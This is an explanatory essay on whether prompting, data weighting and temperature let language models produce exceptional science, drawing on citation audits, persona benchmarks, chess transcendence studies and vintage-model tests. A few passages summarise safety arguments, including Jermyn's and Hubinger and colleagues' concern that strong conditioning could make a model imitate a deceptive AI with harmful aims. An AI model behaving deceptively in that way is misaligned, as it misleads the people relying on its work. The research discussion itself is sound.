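Papers are often highly cited because many researchers need them. A highly cited paper may therefore be a sensible suggestion when a model is given only an abstract, or two sentences around a missing citation.

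Suppose that 30 of 100 authors would cite paper A at a certain point, and that the other 70 would each cite a different, less-known paper. A model that always suggests A matches the author's choice 30% of the time, while a model that suggests papers in the same proportions as the authors cite them matches it only 9.7% of the time (0.3² + 70 × 0.01²). But if all 100 authors accept the first model's suggestion, A gets 100 citations instead of 30 and the other 70 papers get none.

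Part of the measured skew may come from this difference between guessing and sampling. Liu and colleagues ran all six models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model output its most probable token at every step. At a higher temperature, the models would sometimes have named less probable papers, so their skew might have been smaller. The factor of 4.5 therefore may not apply to many varied samples drawn from a model.

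There is some direct evidence that the suggested references are relevant. Algaba and colleagues found that the suggested titles were about as similar in wording to the citing paper's title and abstract as its real references were. Random references from the same field scored much lower. However, titles with no match in the database scored slightly higher than real ones, so this measure shows only that a title fits the topic, not that the paper exists.

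Only 8.8% of GPT-4o's matched references were in the bibliography of the paper in question. But a bibliography isn't a complete list of relevant work, and *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* argues that human citation lists shouldn't serve as a ground truth. Authors leave out papers they haven't read and include their own. In Liu and colleagues' audit, 7% to 10% of human citations went to the authors themselves or their direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% for any model. So some of the ways models cite differently from humans may be improvements.

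To separate relevance from reputation, an experiment has to keep a paper's content fixed and change only the signs of its authority, as *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* does. If a model ranks the same title and abstract higher when the paper has a more prestigious label, relevance can't explain the difference.

The clearest errors are in critical citations. When human authors contrasted their work with someone else's, they usually chose recent papers with fewer citations, presumably because those described the latest competing method. The models chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older on average, and an older paper is a poor substitute for a current competitor even if it is widely cited. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among papers old enough for the models to have known about, so training cut-offs don't fully explain it.

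Even a good guess based on citations can miss transformative work. Botanists rarely cited Mendel's 1866 paper before 1900, so a model trained on the scientific literature of 1890 would have had almost no reason to suggest it, and most human authors of the time wouldn't have cited it either.

### Names and abilities

The audits measure whether a model produces a name or a title, not whether it can produce work of the same quality. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 reproduced a reference to a well-known paper on image recognition almost perfectly, including all 12 authors, which it could have done without understanding anything in the paper.

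A model also learns a paper's reference mostly from text outside the paper. If a reference is about 40 tokens long, a paper with 10,000 citations adds 400,000 tokens of references to a corpus that includes all the citing papers. The paper itself might be 10,000 tokens long and appear once. Deduplication wouldn't change this much, because a single reference is usually too short to count as a repeated passage under Ai2's rules. The corpus would therefore contain 40 times as much text identifying the paper as text from the paper, and none of those references would show how its authors thought of the idea.

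Conversely, a model may have learned a great deal from scientists it fails to recognize, since their papers can be in the training data even if few people discuss them. Green's function is an extreme example. Very few papers that mention it cite George Green, so an audit based on citations would miss most of his influence. Yet a model trained on physics papers would have seen his method thousands of times and might well be able to use it on a new problem.

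## Asking a model for the work of an exceptional researcher

A prompt can also include an eminent scientist's name, or just the word "expert". Someone who wants first-rate physics can open with a heading such as "Nobel Prize-winning research" and let the model continue. Researchers call this *conditioning*, or changing what a model samples by giving it context. It can move far more weight to the tail than Ai2's choice of sources did.

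### How far a heading can shift the odds

Let E mean that an exceptional author wrote a document, and let x be the heading at the top of it. Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(E | x) / P(not E | x) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(x | E) / P(x | not E)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which depend on the corpus. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the heading is to appear on an exceptional author's document than on anyone else's.

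Suppose a corpus of ten million documents contains one by an exceptional author, ten by imitators such as parodists and novelists, 100 by fans of famous scientists, and 1,000 by cranks. These figures are illustrative.

| Author | Documents | Chance of the heading | Expected documents with the heading | Share after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional author | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Imitators | 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
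| Fans | 100 | 1% | 1 | 31% |
| Cranks | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 31% |
| Everyone else | about 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 3% |

The corpus should contain 3.2 documents with this heading, 0.1 of them by the exceptional author. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly will imitate the exceptional author once in 32 tries when it continues from the heading. The heading raises the odds from about 1:10,000,000 to 1:31, a likelihood ratio of about 320,000. Upweighting academic text in Dolma 3 gave a factor of 1.35.

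The corpus still matters because it sets the prior odds, which are multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With 20 documents by exceptional authors instead of one, the same prompt would produce an exceptional author's work 39% of the time instead of 3%.

But the heading doesn't exclude imitators. They use it as often as exceptional authors do, so the odds between the two groups stay at ten to one. A grander heading wouldn't help, because imitators can write that too. If the heading were hard to copy, so that imitators, fans and cranks used it only a hundredth as often, the exceptional author's share would rise to 43%.

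The 10% chance for the exceptional author is generous, because prizes usually come years after publication and prizewinning papers almost never describe themselves as prizewinning. If the chance were 0.1%, the exceptional author's share would fall to about one in 3,100, and most of the text with the heading would be journalism and other restatement. Even at 10%, the exceptional author's share is only one in 32. If one in twenty documents by exceptional authors belongs in the tail, as in the earlier example, the share of tail documents by these authors is one in 640.

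### An extremely capable person

Adam Jermyn proposed a prompt of this kind in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). His first version describes a good person who wants to accomplish a task, then asks for that person's plan. One sample should be about as capable and safe as a random good person, although the model might produce someone who merely considers themselves good. His second version asks for a "good and extremely capable person". Jermyn expects this to bring out the best human performance, but also to raise the risk of bad outcomes. For instance, the model might play a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

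If we draw many samples and keep the best one, the model might go further and play the same biologist on the best day of their life, a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. This is why Jermyn concluded that power and danger rise together.

Probability theory gives his claim a more exact form. For any output a,

P(a | x) = P(a and x) / P(x) ≤ P(a) / P(x)

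so a prompt can raise the expected hidden cost at most 1/P(x)-fold, provided that costs are never negative. This is the quantilizer's guarantee with P(x) in place of q. In the example above, P(x) is 3.2 in ten million, so the bound allows roughly a three-million-fold increase.

The bound is a worst case, and the actual increase depends on who uses the heading. "Nobel Prize-winning research" raised the share of cranks from one in 10,000 to 31%, but a phrase that cranks rarely use could make good science more likely without adding nearly as much bad science. The guarantee still weakens as the prompt becomes less likely, but the danger doesn't have to rise at the same rate as the prompt's power.

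A commenter on Jermyn's post compared ordinary text with training data that includes scores, such as recordings of people playing a video game. With scored data, a developer can ask the model for play in the top 5%. Ordinary text has no scores, but the commenter suggested that a phrase like "Nobel prize winning research" acts as one, because it marks the text after it as the kind good researchers produce. How well this works depends on how accurately people apply the phrase, and few labels in science are as accurate as a chess rating.

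The same commenter suggested asking only for the work of a pretty good biologist, while continually training the model on its own outputs so that the standard of "pretty good" rises. Jermyn preferred this to asking directly for superhuman work but didn't find it very reassuring, because he thought a series of small improvements could still lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous system.

### A full solution to the alignment problem

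In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that no single solution existed and discussed the problem in general terms, recommending that developers define a system's goals and include ethical considerations. Hubinger and colleagues think this was a reasonable prediction, since a paper published under that title today probably wouldn't contain a solution.

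They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. This time the model wrote an introduction describing the report as a full solution, with principles and strategies for designing AI systems. The printed sample doesn't include any of those principles.

The group's name made a technical report more likely and a general article less likely, but a report could begin this way whether it solves the problem or only claims to. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the second text was the model's best attempt. The evidence is also thin, because they show only one sample for each title, and the model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, which makes it harder to tell what caused the change. They removed an earlier example with a future date in the title after further tests left them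 unsure that the date had any real effect.

Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning as working backwards from an observation to whatever most likely produced it. A prompt can include a paper's claim to solve a problem, but it can't establish that the claim is true. One of their examples is the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would suit either a serious book or an April Fools' joke.

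One suggestion is to add observations that would be unlikely if the page were a joke, such as copies of it from several dates, detailed technical reviews, and signed statements from researchers. Another is to label training documents with their real dates and web addresses, so that a prompt could request text from a trusted site. Both would make the heading harder to imitate. But very unlikely details can backfire, because the most likely source of such a text may be someone inventing a prompt.

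### Abilities that no present author has

Even a heading that nobody could fake has a limit. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a model predicts what people would write today, no prompt about the present will bring out an ability that nobody today has. The model will predict a failed attempt, even if the model could have succeeded.

Even if a model could prove a famous unproved conjecture, when given the title "A proof of the conjecture" it would predict how such a paper usually continues, and most papers with titles like that contain a mistake. A better predictor would write a more convincing version of the mistaken proof.

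Dating the prompt 2050 might avoid the problem, but only if the model really predicts the future. GPT-3.5 apparently didn't, since Hubinger and colleagues report that it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they asked for text from a later date. A related model often judged news articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Training on documents in chronological order, or with reliable date labels, might produce a model that predicts the future.

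Asking a model for science beyond human ability might also make it imitate an AI, including one with harmful aims. Hubinger and colleagues draw a comparison with chess, where an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional players in 1990 but came from a computer by 2022. They therefore advise trying increasingly unlikely prompts, measuring how well each works, and stopping when the results no longer improve.

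They hope that careful prompts can safely elicit work as good as the best any person or group could do, but not much better. Past transformative science is within that limit because people did it. But few people at any time could have done it, so a prompt has to make those few more likely as the author than everyone who might only claim to have done it.

### Predicting text and writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it, so the ability of human authors need not limit a model that learns from their text. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors, as in 8,633, 89, 97. The author only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model predicting the page from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far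 harder than multiplying when the numbers are large.

Researchers write the results section of a paper after seeing what happened, while a model has to predict the results from the earlier sections. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against treating the smartest human author as a ceiling on a model's ability.

The argument is right about what training rewards, but it is less informative about what the model produces when someone samples from it. Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, so a perfect predictor would produce tail outputs exactly as often as its corpus contains them. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the related point that generating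 dangerous text would be a prediction error if none of the sources would ever write it.

Training also does little to get the frequency of the tail right. If the tail has probability p in the corpus and the model gives it 2p, the average penalty per document rises by about

p − p ln 2 ≈ 0.31p

With p at one in ten million, that is 0.00000003, while the total penalty on a 10,000-token document could easily be 20,000. A model that makes brilliant documents twice or half as common as they should be would therefore have almost the same training score as a perfect one.

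Yudkowsky compares a model with an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. She is less error-prone than you, but the audience still sees your mistakes when she plays you. A model's extra ability stays hidden in the same way unless the prompt requires it. If a perfect predictor wrote its own list of products and their factors, the list would look like anyone else's. But if a user typed in a 200-digit product whose factors nobody knew, it would have to supply them.

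In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi argues that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it, so a model that learned from chess games with the winner named first might play better than any human if the prompt named it as the winner. Another commenter, titotal, replied that such a model would still be matching patterns from human games. In science, a prompt could describe an experiment that nobody has run and ask for the results. Writing a prompt that requires a new theory is much harder, because the writer would need to know enough about the theory to rule out wrong ones.

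It is also unclear how much of this extra ability real models acquire. Jan Kulveit replied to Yudkowsky that a system with limited computing power has to economize, and that emulating the process behind a person's systematic errors is often the way to predict them that takes the least computing power. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but you can win a third of the time by choosing at random. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that the question also mattered less in practice as developers added synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which give models other ways to exceed their human sources.

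### The search that papers leave out

Yudkowsky notes that people often spend hours or days on a text that a model has to predict in real time. The work behind a scientific paper can take years. Suppose a physicist tries 50 approaches to a problem, writes 4,000 words of notes on each, and publishes a 4,000-word paper on the one that works. The paper is 2% as long as the notes, and it probably doesn't explain why the physicist tried that approach or gave up on the other 49.

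Scientists have long complained that papers misrepresent the reasoning behind the work they report. The biologist Peter Medawar argued this in a 1963 radio talk called "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?" Exceptions include Johannes Kepler's *Astronomia Nova* (1609), which describes many of his failed attempts to fit the orbit of Mars, and Michael Faraday's laboratory diary, which is in print. But such accounts are a very small part of the scientific record.

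A model that imitates an exceptional researcher's papers learns what the end of a successful search looks like. The right prompt can make it very likely to write a confident, well-organized paper with a surprising result. For the result to be correct as well, the model has to do the search that those papers leave out, either in its internal calculations or in text it writes before the paper.

Writing out the intermediate steps helps only as far as the model has learned good steps. Christiano distinguishes a model that directly predicts how a news story will end from one that predicts a person thinking through the story step by step. If the second does better, the model has probably learned useful ways of thinking from people. Papers in much of science omit these steps, so a model has to learn them from textbooks, worked problems, lectures and online discussions. These sources cover routine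 reasoning well but are poor guides to the origins of major discoveries.

Published papers also leave out most of the times an author noticed a mistake and went back. This omission matters because small errors compound over the steps of a long derivation, as they do over the tokens of a recalled reference.

In a 2023 comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader drew on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun to say that after a model wrongly writes that a queen has been captured, it continues as if the capture were real, because chess books don't contain that kind of mistake. Another reader replied that people make such slips too, and correct them. The first reader reported that ChatGPT almost never changed an illegal move when he asked whether it was legal. Reasoning models are much better at checking their work, but they learned this largely by attempting problems with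 known answers and being rewarded for correct final answers. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much a model can learn from the papers of exceptional scientists.

### Tests of expert personas

Telling a model that it is an expert is the simplest version of Jermyn's prompt, and researchers have tested it mostly on questions with known answers. The results conflict. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found no reliable benefit from 162 roles and a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which role-playing made reasoning worse. The paper's own experiments cover six models and include MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

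*Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also used MMLU, along with its corrected version, MMLU-Redux. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions and another model graded the answers from one to five. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined roles such as "mathematician" with step-by-step reasoning and tested 20 models, partly on the algebra problems in AQuA-RAT. The table gives some of the results.

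| Test | Model or persona | Without a persona | With an expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Short persona | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| MMLU | Long persona | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| MMLU-Redux | Llama3-8B | 53.9% | 52.4% |
| Open-ended questions, accuracy out of 5 | GPT-4o mini | 4.054 | 4.052 |
| AQuA-RAT | GPT-4o | 72.4% | 80.3% |
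| AQuA-RAT | Gemma3-12b | 23.2% | 67.3% |

Gemma's 44-point gain is by far the largest, but it probably doesn't reflect better mathematical ability. Its score of 23% without the persona is close to guessing, since AQuA-RAT has five options per question, yet it scored about 86% on another mathematics test, also without a persona. Khan and colleagues extracted answers with a program that took the first part of a response matching the required format, such as a capital letter from A to E. The persona may have changed how Gemma worded its answers, making it easier for the program to find the right letter. Gemma's score on a test of common sense fell from 85% to 33% when the prompt asked it to think step by step, which also suggests a formatting problem.

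GPT-4o's gain of eight points is more believable, but Khan and colleagues tried eight roles on GPT-4o mini and used the best one, so some of the gain may come from a prompt that happened to suit that test. GPT-4.1 scored 80.3% on AQuA-RAT without a role and 82.7% with the role the researchers chose, but 68.5% when it picked its own role from a description of the task. On the other mathematics test, a role changed the scores of OpenAI's five models by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

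Zhuang and colleagues found that bigger models benefited more from an expert persona. On MMLU-Redux, the change was −0.2 points for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and +0.3, +1.2 and +1.8 for those with 8, 14 and 32 billion. They propose that a persona helps only if the model has learned what such an expert knows. That is plausible, but even the largest gain is smaller than the effect of giving the same instruction in different languages, which moved the largest model's score between 83.4% and 85.8%.

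The two studies also had different results for detailed personas. Hu and colleagues found that a longer description lowered accuracy further. Zhuang and colleagues found that, for the smallest Qwen3 model, more detail reduced the accuracy loss in college physics from 7% to zero and in anatomy from 9% to 4%. But they had picked subjects in which the persona had done badly, so some of the recovery could be chance.

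Personas have clearer effects on style. In the open-ended test, a generic expert prompt raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues found that more specific roles added slightly more depth and reduced clarity further. The answers sounded more expert without being more correct, as one would expect if the prompt made the model more likely to write like people who imitate experts as well as like experts.

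Hu and colleagues found a similar division on open-ended tasks. Long expert personas raised scores out of ten by 0.60 for science and 0.65 for extracting information, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when given a mathematician persona. Reasoning models improved on reasoning, coding and science with any persona, and an expert persona matched to the task did no better than a random one. The extra text in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the expertise.

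These small effects don't contradict the likelihood ratio of 320,000, which applies to a model that samples from its whole corpus. Developers have trained chat models to give correct, competent answers. Hubinger and colleagues treat this fine-tuning as another form of conditioning, so the word "expert" may add little further conditioning. The tests also contain questions that any competent specialist can answer. To find out whether a prompt can elicit exceptional work, researchers would need problems on which exceptional scientists do much better than competent ones, and a reliable way to score the answers.

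## Chess models trained on games by players of known strength

Chess provides the hard problems and reliable scoring that the persona tests lacked. Players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, by amounts that depend on the opponent's rating. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston, 2022) puts the expected score of a player rated 100 points above the opponent at 64%, and the standard Elo formula gives about 93% for a 450-point difference.

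### Counting games and counting players

Lichess, a free chess site, has published records of 7.9 billion standard rated games, including 103 million from January 2023. *Exploring how Lichess' players spend their playing time, Part 1 of 2* counts 2,073,569 human accounts active that month. Every game has two players, so the average account played about 100 games.

Most accounts played far less than that. The sequel, *Part 2 of 2*, reports that roughly 20% of players accounted for 80% of the playing time. By time played, these players have an overrepresentation factor of 4, and everyone else has a factor of 0.25. In ultrabullet, the fastest kind of game, about 10% of players accounted for 80% of the time, which gives them a factor of 8.

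Better players also play more. When the Lichess analysis weighted accounts by playing time, the distribution of ratings shifted upwards, and a spike at 1500, where new accounts start, disappeared from all but the slowest games. Chowdhary and colleagues also found, in 123 million games from 2013 to 2016, that experts tend to play more than beginners. Weighting by games instead of by people therefore raises the average quality of play. Nobody can check this as directly for scientific papers.

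The effect on the very best players is limited, though. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a rating of 2500 is at the 99.6th percentile on Lichess, so about 0.4% of players are that strong. If all of them belonged to the most active fifth and played as much as its average member, they would supply 1.6% of the play instead of 0.4%.

### Better than every player in the data

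Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that only imitates people can outplay everyone it imitates. They took about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained small language models on games by players with ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict game transcripts one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

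Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always outputs its most probable token, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues put the model capped at 1000 at about 1450. A player with that rating would be expected to score 93% against the strongest players in that model's training data. At a temperature of 1, where a model plays each move as often as it predicts people would, the advantage disappeared.

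The model capped at 1500 didn't beat its cap at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues think its training data had too little variety. They looked at positions that occurred more than 100 times and found that players' choices varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. In their view, 1000-rated players play like 1500-rated players who make random mistakes, but the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players isn't just random mistakes.

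That is plausible, but two models with different caps ended up at about the same rating, so 1500 may be close to the limit for a network of 50 million parameters that plays without a board as input. Training the same network on games by stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 outplayed all of them, but its rating of 1500 is still roughly average on Lichess.

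### How a low temperature cancels errors

A trained model's probabilities are an average of the players' habits. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from this average can't beat the best player if everyone contributes equally, as in a person-weighted prior. With k players, and R for the expected score,

R(average) = [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] / k ≤ R(best player)

Lowering the temperature changes the average. At temperature τ, sampling raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 therefore shifts probability from unlikely moves to likely ones.

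Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two don't make.

| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Model, temperature 1 | Model, temperature 0.5 | Model, temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| Mistake X | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Mistake Y | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
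| Mistake Z | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 14% | 0% |

Each player makes a mistake more often than not, but their mistakes differ, so the best move is still the most common overall. At a temperature near zero, the model's output amounts to a majority vote, so it plays the best move every time. A model trained only on player 1's games would always play mistake X. If all three players made mistake X 60% of the time, the combined model would also always play X and do worse than any of them.

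In real games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but the benefit came mostly from a few positions, and in some the gain was more than 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and that their blunders differ.

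A literal vote is possible only early in a game, because after about move 15 most positions occur just once in the database. From then on, the model has to generalize from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues also tried low temperatures on a reading test in ordinary English, and several language models answered better. The questions are about a given Wikipedia passage, so they have fairly definite answers, as chess positions do.

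### Knowledge spread over many authors

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform every one of its sources, one of which is cancelling the sources' errors. Instead of chess, they used a network of facts about fictional people and places, which no pretrained model could already know. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these facts. To test error cancellation, the researchers trained a model on paragraphs by 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts correctly. The model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly.

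A model can also learn to rely on whoever knows a subject, which Abreu and colleagues call *skill selection*. This works even when everyone else shares the same misconception, if experts write more about what they know. With enough experts, a model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

Skill selection depends on how much each person writes. Suppose a physicist and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so both score 60% on an even mixture. If they write equal amounts about each field, a model that samples from their text also scores 60%. If each of them writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 84%, even at a temperature of 1. Weighting by document therefore has an advantage over weighting by person when knowledgeable people write the most, even if neither person is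 exceptional.

The third way is *skill generalization*, where the answer combines facts known by different experts. For example, one expert might know who employs a person, and another might know where that employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on single facts and on two-step combinations within one expert's knowledge, then tested it on combinations across experts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Accuracy passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step.

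Varying the wording of the single facts raised the figure from 34% to 37%, but doing the same for the two-step facts made no difference. This slightly supports the earlier argument that varied restatements of a result are more useful than repeated ones.

### Asking for a stronger player

A chess model can also play better if its context includes a high rating, which players can't simply award themselves.

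*ChessGPT* (2023) describes early chess-trained language models whose move choices barely changed with the rating in an ordinary prompt. Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) found that a model trained only on the text of games did represent player skill. A simple classifier could use the model's internal state to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, and did so much better than a classifier applied to an untrained model. Skill helps predict the next move, so training can lead a model to estimate it even if the model hasn't learned to respond to a number in a prompt.

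Later chess models take the rating as a separate input. The one in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* begins each game with a representation of both players' ratings, which mixes a learned "weak" token with a learned "strong" one:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

For a rating k of 2500, the mixture is 20% weak and 80% strong. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a model with separate rating tokens whose move probabilities still change smoothly as the requested rating rises. A rating within the range of the data can therefore shift a model towards the one player in 250 who is that strong.

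Responses to requests outside that range are less predictable. UniMaia's training data contained no ratings below 600, and when asked to play far below that level, the model partly reverted to stronger play, probably because it is built on the network of a strong chess engine. A request for a rating that no human has might similarly bring out whatever the rest of the model has learned, instead of continuing the trend. But Zhang and colleagues mention a counterexample, the Decision Transformer, which learned from recorded attempts at a task labelled with their results. It could achieve a better result than any in its training data when asked for one.

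### Moves that almost nobody plays

Suppose player 3 plays a winning sacrifice 6% of the time in another position, and otherwise plays the safe move that players 1 and 2 always play. The model plays the sacrifice 2% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about once in 2,400 tries at 0.5, and the rate falls toward zero as the temperature approaches zero. If player 3 had supplied 20 times as many games as each of the others, the rate at a temperature of 1 would rise to 5.5%, but it would still fall toward zero as the temperature did.

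A model can outplay everyone in its training data by averaging out their errors, without extra weight on the strongest players, because the right move is already the most popular one. Finding a move that almost no one would play does require that extra weight, unless the system has another way to find moves, such as search. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but it found that move with the help of search and games against itself. Search can also strengthen language models. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes one whose rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training on the results of search.

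A scientific breakthrough usually resembles the rare move. For about 50 years after Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, a majority vote of geologists would probably have rejected it. Zhang and colleagues state that a model's ability to cancel out errors is not evidence that it can produce solutions beyond those of human experts. Abreu and colleagues note that their three categories don't cover "skill discovery".

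Some discoveries come from combining what different people know. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil made blood thinner. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial found some benefit. His reasoning closely resembles the two-step questions that Abreu and colleagues used, and it didn't require an exceptional author in either group of papers.

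Chess is easier than science in ways that affect both kinds of success. Its rules are fixed, and a typical position has only about 30 legal moves, so even an unpopular move can have a measurable probability. But a new scientific theory may need concepts that no earlier paper contains.

Scoring a chess move is also much faster than judging a scientific paper. A sample of 100 moves from the model above at a temperature of 1 has an 87% chance of including the sacrifice. An engine could pick it out in seconds, whereas biologists took 34 years to recognize the importance of Mendel's paper.

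Finally, chess players have recorded billions of games, and they make many of their mistakes independently. A research question may be covered by only a few dozen papers, whose authors learned from the same textbooks and read each other's work. These authors are more likely to share a mistake, and a low temperature would then make a model repeat it more consistently than they did.

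## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

New science is much harder to score than chess because judging it is slow. An examiner can mark an attempt to rediscover past science in minutes, because it is now known which theories of 1866 or 1911 were right. The examiner only needs a model that has never seen the answer. Researchers build such models by training them on text from before a chosen date, the *knowledge cutoff*, and often call them *vintage* language models, a term that comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans. If the weight of great science in the training text lets a model produce more of it, a model trained on everything written before a discovery might make that discovery itself.

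### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, described the best-known version of this test at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) on 17 February 2026. When the moderator asked which capability would convince him that a system had general intelligence, Hassabis proposed training one with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). The transcript dates Einstein's theory to 1950, evidently a slip; the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives the correct year, 1915. Hassabis was sure that existing AI systems would fail and thought success was a few years away.

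General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, and by 1911 much of the preparation for it was complete. Special relativity was six years old, and Minkowski had recast it as geometry. Einstein had argued in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and in 1911 he used this to predict that the sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The mathematicians Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the necessary calculus for curved spaces a decade earlier. A model that passed the test would be finishing a project that Einstein, a transformative scientist, had already half completed, and its training data would include his work.

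An examiner could mark the result with two numbers. In general relativity, the point where a planet comes closest to the sun moves forward on each orbit by an angle of

6πGM / [c² a (1 − e²)]

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this adds up to 43 arcseconds per century. Light that grazes the sun bends by 4GM / (c²R), where R is the sun's radius, or 1.75 arcseconds, about twice Einstein's prediction of 1911. The bending of light makes the better check. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit moved by roughly 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed, so a model could repeat that number without any theory behind it. Nobody had published the larger figure for light before 1915.

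The largest vintage models so far have been trained mainly on English text, so even one with the right cutoff date would lack most of what Einstein worked from. His papers of 1907 and 1911 were in German, and Ricci-Curbastro and Levi-Civita wrote theirs in French.

Hassabis also gave a reason to doubt that text alone is enough. He said that taste, the ability to ask the right question, separates great scientists from good ones, and that people develop it by doing research as well as by learning from great teachers. IISc's director, Govindan Rangarajan, argued that training on feedback from many people pulls a model back to the mean. He suggested that a single master scientist could mentor a model like an apprentice, which would amount to a person-weighted prior with all the weight on one person.

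### Why a modern model can't just pretend

Telling an existing model that the year is 1911 would take far less computing than training a new one on older text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested a similar approach in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the 21st century, even when the prompt included 20 examples from the period.

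They also asked about subjects that people understood differently in 1914, such as beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus. Expert readers found 64% of GPT-4o's answers plausible for the time. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers contained a disclaimer like "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which only someone who knew the answer could write.

Fine-tuning a smaller version of GPT-4o on a few hundred period passages raised the share of plausible passages to 80%. But readers asked to pick the authentic passage from four chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time.

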